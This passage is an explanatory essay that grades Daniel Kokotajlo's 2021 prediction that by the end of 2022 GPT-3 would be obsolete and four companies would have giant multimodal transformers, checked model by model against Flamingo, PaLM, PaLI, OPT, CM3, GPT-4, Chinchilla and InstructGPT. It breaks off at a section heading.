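# Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast for 2022: GPT-3 obsolete and giant multimodal transformers at four companies

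## What Kokotajlo predicted for 2022, and what existed in August 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI forecaster best known as the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about AI agents able to take control away from humans. He posted his first long forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, on 6 August 2021, almost sixteen months before ChatGPT was released. He was then working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and he posted it on LessWrong, a web forum where AI is a popular topic. The forecast is written as a story that goes year by year from 2022 to 2026.

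Kokotajlo opens his 2022 chapter by predicting that GPT-3, a text-generating model OpenAI published in 2020, will be obsolete. He also predicts that four companies will own models about as large that learned from images and video as well as text. These predictions fill two sentences but contain at least five separate claims, some much bolder than others given what already existed in August 2021.

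### How he wrote the story, and how far he believed it

The story came out of an online workshop that Kokotajlo and Katja Grace organised for 25 and 26 June 2021. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked participants to write plausible future histories ("vignettes"), which did not need literary merit, then critique one another's, revise them and repeat.

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as though that history had happened, and so on for each later year. He posted the years up to 2026 to get feedback and meant to continue until the story reached some ending such as extinction or utopia. He thought most stories start from the ending and arrange events to reach it, which is a bad way to find out what would really happen. Because he worked forwards, 2022 is the only year not built on invented history, so any mistakes in it come from misjudging the world of August 2021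 or the months just after.

Kokotajlo called the story as realistic as he could make it, meaning that he knew of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible. But he wrote in *What 2026 looks like*, "I fully expect the actual world to diverge quickly from the trajectory". He said that anyone who wanted to hold that divergence against him should first produce a story they had written in 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, posted a rival list of predictions in the comments. The post's original title included "Daniel's median future", which Kokotajlo later dropped because he preferred the plainer title.

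Kokotajlo similarly said in an interview with Clara Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had made his best guess at each year without being confident of every item. He pointed out that a complete story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims. For example, five unrelated claims with a 70 per cent chance each would all come true only about 17 per cent of the time. Kokotajlo's claims are related, so his odds were probably better than that, but he never expected to meet a standard that required every claim to be true.

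### The two sentences, taken apart

"GPT-3 is finally obsolete," Kokotajlo begins. Then: "OpenAI, Google, Facebook, and DeepMind all have gigantic multimodal transformers". A transformer is the type of neural network behind GPT-3, and a multimodal one learns from more than one kind of data. These models are about as big as GPT-3, but their makers have trained them on "images, video, maybe audio too". Their data are also better in general. The claims, with what the wording leaves open:

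- **GPT-3 is obsolete.** Kokotajlo names no test. A model can be obsolete because better ones exist somewhere, or because nobody has a reason to use it any more, and those can happen at different times.
- **Four named companies each have such a model.** "Have" does not require a product, so a model that stayed inside the company would count. Google and DeepMind count separately, although both belonged to Alphabet.
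- **Each model is about as large as GPT-3.** He gives no margin. But his 2023 chapter has the models growing "even bigger", with the biggest at about half a trillion parameters, so for 2022 he presumably had something well short of that in mind.
- **The training data include images and video.** Only audio gets a "maybe". Read strictly, a model that learned from text and still images falls short.
- **The data are better.** This is the hardest claim to check from outside, since a company can keep its training data to itself.

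Kokotajlo makes a much stronger claim a few paragraphs later. He writes that, thanks to multimodal pre-training (the long first phase of training, on general data) and the further training that followed it, "the models of 2022 make GPT-3 look like GPT-1". GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, had roughly 100 million parameters, and GPT-3 was more than a thousand times larger. Kokotajlo was predicting a similar leap in quality with hardly any growth in size, so the improvement had to come from the data and the training.

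The rest of the chapter covers how the models are used. Companies fine-tune them as chatbots, which people enjoy and pay for but intellectuals find shallow. The first programming libraries for prompts appear, along with what Kokotajlo calls "bureaucracies", in which several runs of a model work together on one job, such as finding and buying a USB stick. These are not yet of much use in 2022.

### What GPT-3 was

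GPT-3 works on sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the transformer calculates how much weight to give each earlier token, passes the result through many layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens.

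GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. The original GPT had 12 layers, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists the sizes of earlier models: about 100 million parameters for GPT-1, 1.5 billion for GPT-2, then 8, 11 and 17 billion for later models from other teams. GPT-3 was thus ten times larger than any earlier dense model. A dense model uses all of its parameters on every input. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, so it can have many more parameters without a proportional increase in computation. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called GPT-3 the largest known dense language model.

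GPT-3 was trained only on text. Filtered web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, made up 60 per cent of the mix, and the rest was a second set of web pages, books and English Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues had cut 45 terabytes of raw web text to 570 gigabytes to improve its quality. They also drew more heavily on the sources they trusted, so training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text. Kokotajlo's prediction of "higher-quality data" was the safest of his claims because OpenAI was already improving its training data.

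GPT-3 became famous for few-shot use, in which the user puts worked examples of a task into the prompt (typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 tests), adds a new case, and lets the model continue the pattern. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The usual way to get a language model to do a task had been fine-tuning, which changes the parameters by training the model further on thousands of examples of that task. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) classes few-shot use as "in-context learning".

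On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent correctly with no examples and 71.2 per cent with a few. The best fine-tuned version of Google's T5, a model one-sixteenth the size, scored 60.5 per cent. But on Natural Questions, which tests finer-grained facts, the same T5 model scored 36.6 per cent to GPT-3's 29.9. Fine-tuning could evidently make up for a large difference in size, at least on some tasks, and Brown and colleagues had left fine-tuning GPT-3 for later work. Kokotajlo expected the models of 2022 to be fine-tuned routinely. I think that is the best-founded part of his case for a large jump in quality without a large jump in size.

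### Multimodal models in the summer of 2021

A transformer can learn from pictures once engineers turn each picture into a sequence, for example by cutting it into patches or coding it as a string of symbols. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues had already listed as a limitation that the model had not learned from anything beyond text, such as video or physical interaction, and suggested adding images.

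*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarizes a workshop on GPT-3 that OpenAI, Stanford and other institutions held in October 2020. Participants largely agreed that large multimodal models would become more common, but they agreed less about the benefit. Some thought that extra kinds of data would mainly speed up learning, and some argued that GPT-3 was already multimodal because its text included tables and computer code. Participants also suggested that the developer of a large language model might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce it. Kokotajlo's general direction was therefore close to common opinion among specialists, but he took a risk by specifying the date, the size and the companies.

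OpenAI announced two multimodal systems in January 2021, CLIP and DALL-E. CLIP learned to match captions to pictures from 400 million captioned images, but it cannot write text. DALL-E draws a picture from a caption. Tamkin and colleagues describe it as a multimodal version of GPT-3, but it had 12 billion parameters, about a fifteenth as many as GPT-3. In May 2021, Google announced MUM, a model for its search engine. MUM handled text and images, and Google planned to add video and audio. Google did not publish the model's size.

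There was little evidence that training on images made a model better at language. A month after Kokotajlo's post, *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?* (2021) compared two multimodal models, VideoBERT and VisualBERT, with versions trained only on text, and found that the multimodal versions did not represent words and sentences significantly better. This is a reason not to assume that multimodal training helps, but both models were far smaller than GPT-3, so the result leaves open what such training does at 175 billion parameters.

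### The objections under the post

Jozdien, a LessWrong user, was quick to doubt that the other companies were close. GPT-2 had been out for two and a half years, which should have been long enough for Google, Facebook and DeepMind to see its promise, yet GPT-3 looked like the only real improvement since. Jozdien concluded that several more multimodal models of GPT-3's size were probably further off than 2022. This was a fair reading of the published record, though companies do not publish everything they train.

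But another user, SoerenMind, had heard a rumour that Google already had a multimodal model of around 100 billion parameters. SoerenMind's main objection was to the forecast for 2023. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, but a model with half a trillion parameters would be only about three times the size of GPT-3, and SoerenMind questioned why such a modest increase would make much difference.

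Kokotajlo replied that he was not confident in that part, and that he was not relying on size. He expected better data, including multimodal data, and longer training. A company that runs its model for millions of users has reason to keep the model smaller and train it longer than would be most efficient for training alone, because every extra parameter adds to the cost of each answer. Most of all, he expected gains from fine-tuning, and he cited Codex, OpenAI's programming model, as proof of how much fine-tuning could do.

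A commenter objected to the Codex example, pointing out that OpenAI's researchers had seen no improvement in final performance when they started from a trained language model instead of from scratch. On this view, Codex showed the value of specialising in code but was little evidence about fine-tuning. Kokotajlo replied that Codex was still a fine-tuned GPT model, since starting from one made training converge faster, but he conceded the point about final performance. That concession applies to code, which is plentiful enough that a head start from general text stops mattering. Good examples of answering questions or holding a conversation are much scarcer, so the head start should be worth more there.

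A footnote limits Kokotajlo's figures for model size to dense parameters, so a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters would not by itself have contradicted his forecast. When another commenter passed on a rumour that GPT-4 might have 32 trillion parameters, Kokotajlo said that a dense model of that size by 2023 would surprise him and make him expect advanced AI sooner, unless it performed worse than the scaling trends implied.

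He also wrote that if Google's rumoured model existed and was worse than GPT-3, "that would be evidence against my forecast", though he added that there were still two years to go. He was answering a question about 2023, but the same evidence would count just as much against his forecast for 2022, when he predicted that models of about that size would be far better than GPT-3.

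## Did four companies have giant multimodal transformers by the end of 2022?

Only DeepMind clearly had one by the end of 2022. OpenAI had probably trained one too, but did not announce it until March 2023. Google and Meta (Facebook's name since October 2021) each had a text model at least as large as GPT-3 and a much smaller multimodal model. Neither is known to have built a giant multimodal model before the year ended.

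How many companies pass depends on how strictly one reads Kokotajlo's sentence, which sets tests of size, modality, company and possession.

A model within a factor of three of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters has 58 to 525 billion, and one within a factor of ten has 17.5 billion to 1.75 trillion. The narrower range is closer to what Kokotajlo wrote, because the wider one extends down almost to the size of the models that GPT-3 had dwarfed.

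"Multimodal" here means combining text with images and video, and Google and DeepMind count as separate companies. "Having" a model can mean that a company had trained it by 31 December 2022, even in secret, or that the public knew about it by then. Kokotajlo's wording fits the first reading, but at the time outsiders could only check what the companies had announced.

### DeepMind: Flamingo

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, presented a DeepMind model with about 80 billion parameters. Its prompts can mix text with images or video, and its output is text. DeepMind started from two networks that it had already trained: Chinchilla, a text-only transformer with 70 billion parameters, and a vision encoder with 435 million. The researchers froze both, meaning that they left the existing parameters alone and trained only new parts placed between them. The combined model works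 like this:

1. The vision encoder turns a picture into a grid of features, which are numbers describing each region. DeepMind had trained it to match pictures with their captions. With video, it processes sampled frames one at a time.
2. A small transformer, the Perceiver Resampler, condenses the features into 64 visual tokens, however large the picture or long the clip. This keeps the later steps cheap.
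3. New layers, one before every seventh layer of Chinchilla, let each position in the text draw on the visual tokens of the most recent picture or clip.
4. A gate multiplies the output of each new layer by a number that starts at zero. At first, therefore, the combined model behaves exactly like Chinchilla, and pictures gain influence only as training moves that number away from zero.

The model was still trained to predict the next piece of text, but it could now use pictures as well. The training data was 43 million web pages with their images in place, about 2.1 billion captioned images, and 27 million captioned videos averaging 22 seconds.

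Alayrac and colleagues tested Flamingo on 16 image and video benchmarks, giving it only a few worked examples in the prompt. With 32 examples, it beat the best fine-tuned systems on six of the benchmarks. On OKVQA, where questions about a picture require outside knowledge, Flamingo scored 57.8, against 54.4 for a system fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. On VQAv2, a larger set of questions about pictures, it scored 67.6, against 80.2 for a system fine-tuned on 444,000 examples.

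DeepMind published Flamingo in April 2022. It is within a factor of three of GPT-3's size and was trained on both images and video. One objection is that most of its parameters were trained only on text, since 70 billion of them come from Chinchilla. The vision encoder and the new parts total about 10.6 billion parameters, which on their own would fail even the factor-of-ten test.

DeepMind had a good reason to freeze the language model. Using a 3-billion-parameter version, Alayrac and colleagues compared freezing the language model with training it further alongside the new parts. Each version's score was its performance as a percentage of the best published results, averaged over five benchmarks. The frozen version scored 70.7% and the version with further training scored 62.7%, apparently because the language model forgot some of what it had learned from text. A version whose language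 model started from random parameters scored 57.8%. These were shortened training runs on a small model, so the results may not hold for a full training run at 80 billion parameters.

Flamingo should count as a hit. It is a very large transformer-based model that DeepMind trained on text, images and video, and Kokotajlo didn't say that every parameter had to learn from all three. But he also expected multimodal pre-training to help make the models of 2022 far better than GPT-3. Flamingo is no evidence for that, because Chinchilla's parameters never changed, so training on images could not improve its language ability.

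### DeepMind: Gato

A month later DeepMind published a model that was much closer to the idea of one network for everything, but much too small to count as giant. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single transformer trained to write text, caption images, play video games and move a robot arm, all with the same parameters.

Gato works by turning every kind of data into one sequence. Pieces of words become whole numbers from 0 to 31,999. Images become patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order. Button presses are already whole numbers. Continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint, go into 1,024 bins numbered from 32,000 upwards. A game or robot session then becomes a repeating pattern of observation, separator and action, in that order. Gato learned to predict the text and actions in these sequences, but not the images. When Gato controls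 a robot, software converts each predicted action back into a movement, and the resulting camera image joins the sequence for the next prediction.

Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist system that supplied the task's training data. Gato passed 50 on more than 450 of 604 tasks, and it matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. It was weaker at conversation, where its replies were often superficial or factually wrong. Text and captioned images made up only about 15 per cent of its training mix.

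Gato had 1.18 billion parameters, about 1/150 as many as GPT-3. Reed and colleagues chose that size so the model could control a real robot without delay. They found that performance rose with size across three versions, so a bigger Gato was an obvious next step, but DeepMind did not publish one in 2022. Gato's successor for robot arms, described in *RoboCat* (2023), was the same size.

### Google: PaLM and PaLI

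Google's largest dense model of 2022 was PaLM, published in April, with 540 billion parameters. It was slightly more than three times the size of GPT-3, which is close enough to fit the forecast, but it doesn't count as multimodal because Google trained it only on text, including computer code.

Google's best multimodal candidate was *PaLI*, published in September 2022 (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Its largest version joined a 13-billion-parameter language model to a 4-billion-parameter vision transformer. It had 16.9 billion parameters in total, just under the 17.5 billion needed to pass the factor-of-ten test. It was trained on still images and on text in more than 100 languages, but not on video.

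PaLI was more thoroughly multimodal than Flamingo in that its language model itself learned from images. For most of the training, Chen and colleagues froze the vision part and updated the language part. They mixed in text-only tasks to keep the model from forgetting its language skills, and PaLI stayed about as accurate on language tests as the model they had started from. After fine-tuning, it scored 149.1 on a standard captioning test, against 138.1 for Flamingo, though it had only about a fifth of the parameters.

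Both projects also support Kokotajlo's claim about better data, at least for images. Chen and colleagues collected 10 billion images from the web and kept only the 10% whose text matched best. DeepMind added 312 million images with longer and more careful captions to a noisier collection from the public web.

In June 2022, Google also published Parti, a 20-billion-parameter transformer that generates images from captions. It meets the looser size test, but it cannot write text, so it was hardly a successor to GPT-3. The rumour that SoerenMind passed on in 2021 is not enough to score a forecast, and neither is MUM, whose size is unknown.

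### Meta: OPT and CM3

Meta had one model of the right size and another trained on the right kind of data. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the first, OPT-175B, which Meta built to match GPT-3 and offered to outside researchers. It has the same number of parameters and layers as GPT-3, and its average scores were close to GPT-3's when the prompt contained no examples. Its training data, about 180 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and Reddit discussions, contained no images.

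*CM3* (Aghajanyan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer on news and Wikipedia pages, with each picture replaced by 256 tokens at the same place in the page. The model learned to predict both words and picture tokens, so it could write a caption for an image or draw an image for a caption. This is close to what Kokotajlo seems to have had in mind, with one network learning from everything at once. But the largest CM3 model had 13 billion parameters, less than a thirteenth of GPT-3's count, and it wasn't trained on video.

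Meta was probably capable of building the model Kokotajlo described. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that CM3 was still improving with size, and a few months later Zhang and colleagues showed that Meta could train a model with 175 billion parameters on 992 processors. But the forecast requires a company to have such a model, so Meta does not count under either size range.

### OpenAI: GPT-4

OpenAI published no large multimodal language model in 2022, so on the evidence available that December, Kokotajlo was wrong about the company that might have seemed his safest prediction. That assessment changed in March 2023, when OpenAI announced GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model accepts images as well as text and had finished training in August 2022.

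That date alone doesn't prove that the model could already handle images, since a company can add vision later, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla. But OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) says that GPT-4V, the name for GPT-4 with image input, finished training in 2022. It also says that the training process was the same as GPT-4's, beginning with next-word prediction on "a large dataset of text and image data". So OpenAI had the image version before the deadline, even if some of the work on vision came after August.

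Users had to wait much longer for image input. At the announcement in March 2023, OpenAI released only text input and called image input a research preview. It gave early access to one partner, Be My Eyes, whose app describes photographs for blind people. The trial began with nearly 200 testers and had grown to 16,000 by September. On 25 September 2023, OpenAI said paying ChatGPT users would get image input over the next two weeks, Digital Trends reported.

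Whether OpenAI met the forecast depends on what "have" means. It trained GPT-4 months before the end of 2022, but announced it about ten weeks after the year ended and made it available to ordinary customers about nine months after. Kokotajlo's wording supports using the training date, which would count GPT-4 for 2022.

Two doubts remain, about GPT-4's size and about video. OpenAI withheld the number of parameters, citing competition and safety, so nobody outside the company can apply the size test. GPT-4 outscored every earlier language model OpenAI compared it with, including PaLM, so it would be surprising if it were much smaller than GPT-3. Its scores don't establish its size, though, because Chinchilla had already shown that a smaller model with more training can beat a larger one. As for video, OpenAI mentions only text and images in the training data, and *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023),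 an early study of GPT-4V by Microsoft researchers, lists the model's inputs as text, single images, and several images mixed with text.

### The count

The table gives each company's closest candidates as of 31 December 2022.

| Company | Model | Parameters | Within 3× of GPT-3 | Within 10× | Images | Video | Publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Flamingo | 80 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
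| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Not stated | No, but trained |
| Google | PaLM | 540 billion | Slightly over | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Google | PaLI | 16.9 billion | No | Slightly under | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | OPT-175B | 175 billion | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | CM3 | 13 billion | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The forecast was right about one of the four companies if video is required and only public models count. Dropping the video requirement and counting secret models adds OpenAI, provided GPT-4 was large enough. Also accepting models a tenth the size of GPT-3, and rounding PaLI up to that size, adds Google and brings the total to three, but Meta doesn't qualify under any of these interpretations.

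Two out of four is the fairest count. Video was a small part of Kokotajlo's forecast, and he said nothing about publication. But counting PaLI would mean calling it "about as large" as a model ten times its size.

### When the others arrived

Google combined images with a language model of the scale Kokotajlo forecast in March 2023, when it introduced PaLM-E. The model joined the PaLM language model to a 22-billion-parameter vision transformer, for a total of 562 billion parameters, and was trained on images, text and robot data. The clearest date for video is December 2023, when Google announced Gemini, a family of models trained on text, images, audio and video together. Google did not disclose the size of the larger versions.

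By then it no longer made sense to score Google and DeepMind separately, because Alphabet had merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's other main AI lab, in April 2023. The combined group built Gemini. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 essay with later notes by its author, attributes the merger to the shock of ChatGPT's success and says the merger ended the work on Gato because DeepMind had to concentrate on Gemini.

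OpenAI added video as an input in May 2024 with GPT-4o, whose size is also undisclosed. Meta came last, in July 2024, when it described experiments that attached image and video encoders to its Llama 3 language models, the largest of which had 405 billion parameters. Meta inserted new layers between frozen ones, much as DeepMind had in Flamingo, so anyone who rejects Flamingo as a text model with vision added should reject these models too. Even if they count, Meta was about a year and a half late.

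In 2026, image input is a standard feature of the leading companies' general-purpose models.

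## Was GPT-3 obsolete in 2022?

The GPT-3 model that OpenAI published in 2020 was obsolete for most purposes by the end of 2022, but the improved versions that OpenAI built from it were among the best language models the public could use. Whether GPT-3 was obsolete therefore depends on whether the name includes those versions.

"Obsolete" is ambiguous too. It can mean that a laboratory has a better model, that the public can get a better one, or that nobody has a reason to choose the old one. DeepMind had a better model than the original GPT-3 by March 2022, and OpenAI's customers could get one that year. But at least one developer still wanted GPT-3 when OpenAI withdrew it in January 2024.

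### Better models in the laboratories

Chinchilla, the text model that DeepMind built into Flamingo, had 70 billion parameters, two-fifths of GPT-3's count. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced it, compares the two on these tests, among others:

| Test | What it measures | Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 5 | 43.9% | 67.6% |
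| Natural Questions | Factual questions | 64 | 29.9% | 35.5% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 64 | 71.2% | 72.3% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 0 | 60.5% | 83.7% |
| Winogrande | What a pronoun refers to | 0 | 70.2% | 74.9% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 0 | 78.9% | 80.8% |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 0 | 81.0% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla beat GPT-3 in every comparison, but some of the margins are tiny. The MMLU result is the most impressive. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on that test, and Chinchilla was more than twice as far above that as GPT-3. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score by June 2023 would be 63.4 per cent. Chinchilla beat that more than a year early. The paper also reports large leads on two reading tests, but those results are not comparable because GPT-3's prompts had a different format.

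Losing on one test would not have made GPT-3 obsolete. Google's T5 had already beaten it on Natural Questions, by slightly more than Chinchilla did, but only after further training for that one task. Chinchilla was a general model that could be used in the same way as GPT-3, and it was at least slightly better at everything in the table.

DeepMind got this improvement mainly by training a smaller model on more text. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by its training tokens. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can therefore train a larger model only by using less text. DeepMind's researchers trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters according to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024). They found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

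By that rule, GPT-3 was badly undertrained. OpenAI used about two tokens per parameter, as *EfficientLLM* (2025) points out, while DeepMind used 20 for Chinchilla. A model of GPT-3's size should have had about 4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens imply only about 1.9 times GPT-3's training computation.

In his 2021 reply to SoerenMind, Kokotajlo predicted smaller models with longer training, to reduce the compute needed for each answer. DeepMind's researchers also mention that saving, but they mainly found that training smaller models for longer gives better results even when only training compute is counted. Kokotajlo's prediction was right, and this finding is a stronger reason for it than the one he gave.

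### What the public could use

Chinchilla was no help to the public, because DeepMind kept it private. OpenAI's customers got their improvement from fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 itself.

The original GPT-3 continues text in the way a web page might continue. If a user asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm about a career, it may produce the ideas, or it may produce several more requests of the same kind. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained it to do what the user asked. They called the result InstructGPT, and made it in three steps:

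1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. They had written most of these prompts themselves, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the answers.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, from best to worst. The researchers used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
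3. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to 31,000 more prompts, and the reward model scored them. After each round, the training software adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Ouyang and colleagues then had contractors compare the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. In tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

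OpenAI's product names make it hard to say where GPT-3 ends. The company sold the original as "davinci" and an early instruction-tuned version as "text-davinci-001". In 2022 it added text-davinci-002, then text-davinci-003 in late November, and on 30 November it released ChatGPT, a free public chatbot from the same line of models. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, lists text-davinci-001 as GPT-3 but text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 as GPT-3.5 in *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. Many users called all of them GPT-3, and one LessWrong commenter wrote in November 2022 that a GPT-3 variant, text-davinci-002, was still the best model on sale.

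It is fairer to test the original model, since most people meant that one by GPT-3 in August 2021. It had clearly been replaced. But Kokotajlo's next sentence is about giant multimodal transformers, and he probably expected those to replace it. Instead, customers mostly got the same kind of text model with better training.

### When OpenAI withdrew the original

OpenAI announced in 2023 that the original GPT-3 model, davinci, would no longer be available from 4 January 2024, more than a year after the end of Kokotajlo's forecast period. It withdrew the improved versions, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, on the same date.

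OpenAI moved users of the instruction-tuned models to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but it moved users of the original GPT-3 to davinci-002. This is a different model from text-davinci-002 and isn't trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's description of davinci-002 recommends GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for most customers, but some probably still wanted an untuned model, since OpenAI built a new one.

There were some reasons to want the original GPT-3 in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made GPT-3 worse at several public tests, including two of reading comprehension and one of French-to-English translation. They greatly reduced the damage by mixing in some of the original kind of training. A customer with one of these narrow tasks might therefore have done as well, or slightly better, with the original model.

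OpenAI emailed a reminder to customers who in the previous 14 days had used any of the models it was retiring, according to a copy in *PSA*, a post on its developer forum. Those models included text-davinci-003, so the email doesn't show how many people still used the original GPT-3. But in *Old models are already gone*, another forum post, a developer complained about losing access to GPT-3, which they still needed for "documentation tests".

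GPT-3 was therefore still useful for some purposes in 2022. But uselessness for every purpose is a very strict test of obsolescence, and hardly any technology would meet it two years after its release.

### What Kokotajlo conceded

Around December 2022, a reader commented under *What 2026 looks like* that its predictions for that year seemed "just a touch over the mark". The reader did not think GPT-3 was obsolete yet and suggested mid-2023 or the release of GPT-4 as a better date. The reader also thought Kokotajlo should expect slightly slower AI development.

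Kokotajlo replied that GPT-3 was definitely obsolete in one sense, because there was "pretty much no reason to use original GPT-3 anymore". He added that people had been crediting GPT-3 with things GPT-3.5 had done, so the original was probably worse than the reader remembered. Another reader agreed that GPT-3 was obsolete.

But Kokotajlo also accepted that his forecast could reasonably be read as more optimistic than what happened. He admitted that when he wrote the story, he had imagined "somewhat better" models by the end of 2022 than were publicly available.

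I think he is right in both his defence and his admission. The defence works for the original model, since "pretty much" allows for its few remaining uses. The admission matters more for judging the forecast, because it concerns how good he thought the new models would be, which "obsolete" doesn't specify.

The admission covers only public models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and Kokotajlo said in another comment that he had seen unpublished work at OpenAI. GPT-4's release in March 2023 met the reader's test for when GPT-3 would be obsolete, so even by that test Kokotajlo was less than three months early.

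### Did the models of 2022 make GPT-3 look like GPT-1?

No model published in 2022 came close to repeating the thousandfold increase in size from GPT-1 to GPT-3. Google's PaLM had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3, and Chinchilla had fewer.

The same is true of training computation. GPT-3 would have needed more than a thousand times as much as GPT-1 even if both had trained on the same amount of text. For PaLM to use a thousand times as much computation as GPT-3, Google would have had to train it on nearly 100 trillion tokens, about 70 times as many as DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

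But the leap Kokotajlo predicted was in quality, so the comparison that counts is one of ability.

Whether Chinchilla improved on GPT-3 as much as GPT-3 improved on GPT-1 depends on the test. If GPT-1 had guessed on MMLU's exam questions, it would have scored about 25 per cent, 19 percentage points below GPT-3. Chinchilla scored almost 24 points above GPT-3, so its gain was at least as large. On Natural Questions, Chinchilla gained less than 6 points. A model as small as GPT-1 can store few facts and would presumably have scored close to zero, which would make GPT-3's gain about five times as large as Chinchilla's. TriviaQA shows even less progress after GPT-3, although GPT-3's score was already so high that no model could have gained more than 29 points.

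Test scores are a crude way to compare generations of models. GPT-3 also made few-shot use popular. Instruction tuning then made prompting much easier, and ChatGPT introduced it to people who had never tried it. These changes made the models much more useful, but early ChatGPT users disagreed about how much of the improvement was new ability. Some thought a patient user could already have got most of the same results from GPT-3.

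"Make GPT-3 look like GPT-1" was therefore an exaggeration for the models the public could use in 2022. It was accurate for only some abilities, and Kokotajlo's own admission supports this conclusion.

### Did fine-tuning and multimodal training cause the improvement?

Kokotajlo attributed the leap he predicted to fine-tuning and multimodal pre-training. The evidence for fine-tuning is strong. Ouyang and colleagues also tested an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, and their contractors preferred its answers to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. By this measure, fine-tuning improved answers more than a 135-fold increase in size did. Both models had the same architecture, so the comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning unusually well.

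But the contractors were judging how well an answer served the person who asked, and the fine-tuning had trained the small model for exactly that. Their preference doesn't mean that the small model knew as much as the large one or reasoned as well. The losses on reading and translation tests show that fine-tuning can improve a model's answers without improving all of its abilities.

Multimodal training can't explain the gains described here. DeepMind trained Chinchilla only on text, and InstructGPT was GPT-3 with further training on written prompts and answers. The multimodal models of 2022 also give little evidence that multimodal training improves language ability. DeepMind left Chinchilla's parameters unchanged when it built Flamingo, and Google's PaLI was only about as good at language as the text model it came from.

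GPT-4 is the most plausible exception, since OpenAI trained the version that accepts pictures on both text and images. It was much better than GPT-3, but OpenAI had changed far more than the kinds of training data, so comparing the two models cannot show how much the images contributed.

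## How later readers graded the forecast, and what the grades show

Later readers mostly graded Kokotajlo's story as a whole, and they graded it highly. Of the five gradings published between November 2022 and 2026, only one discusses the claim about giant multimodal transformers in its text, and its author thought the claim had failed. None of the five texts mentions PaLM, Flamingo, Gato or GPT-4, the models a reader would need to look at to check that claim.

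### Two verdicts from late 2022

A LessWrong reader made the earliest assessment in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Meta had just announced Cicero, an AI that played the negotiation game Diplomacy about as well as good human players. Kokotajlo had predicted this for 2025, so the reader cited Cicero as a sign that AI was moving faster than some had expected.

Another commenter objected that anyone using Kokotajlo's post to measure progress should also count the predictions that had not come true. GPT-3 was not obsolete, because a variant of it was still the best model developers could buy, and giant multimodal transformers had not arrived. But the commenter thought Kokotajlo had been quite right about "bureaucracies", since much recent progress had come from better prompts and from combining language models.

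The commenter was too harsh about multimodal models, since DeepMind had already published Flamingo. But the comment accurately described what the public could use.

Kokotajlo reviewed his own forecast about a month after ChatGPT came out, in a comment under *What 2026 looks like*. He had felt "mildly bad" about building the story around chatbots, but the public's response to ChatGPT persuaded him that things were "basically on trend". He was judging only the chatbot part of the forecast, and didn't discuss the models' size or training data. He also wrote that he now expected advanced AI somewhat sooner. He was working at OpenAI by then, but said this change came mostly from public information.

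### Spicer's seven out of nine

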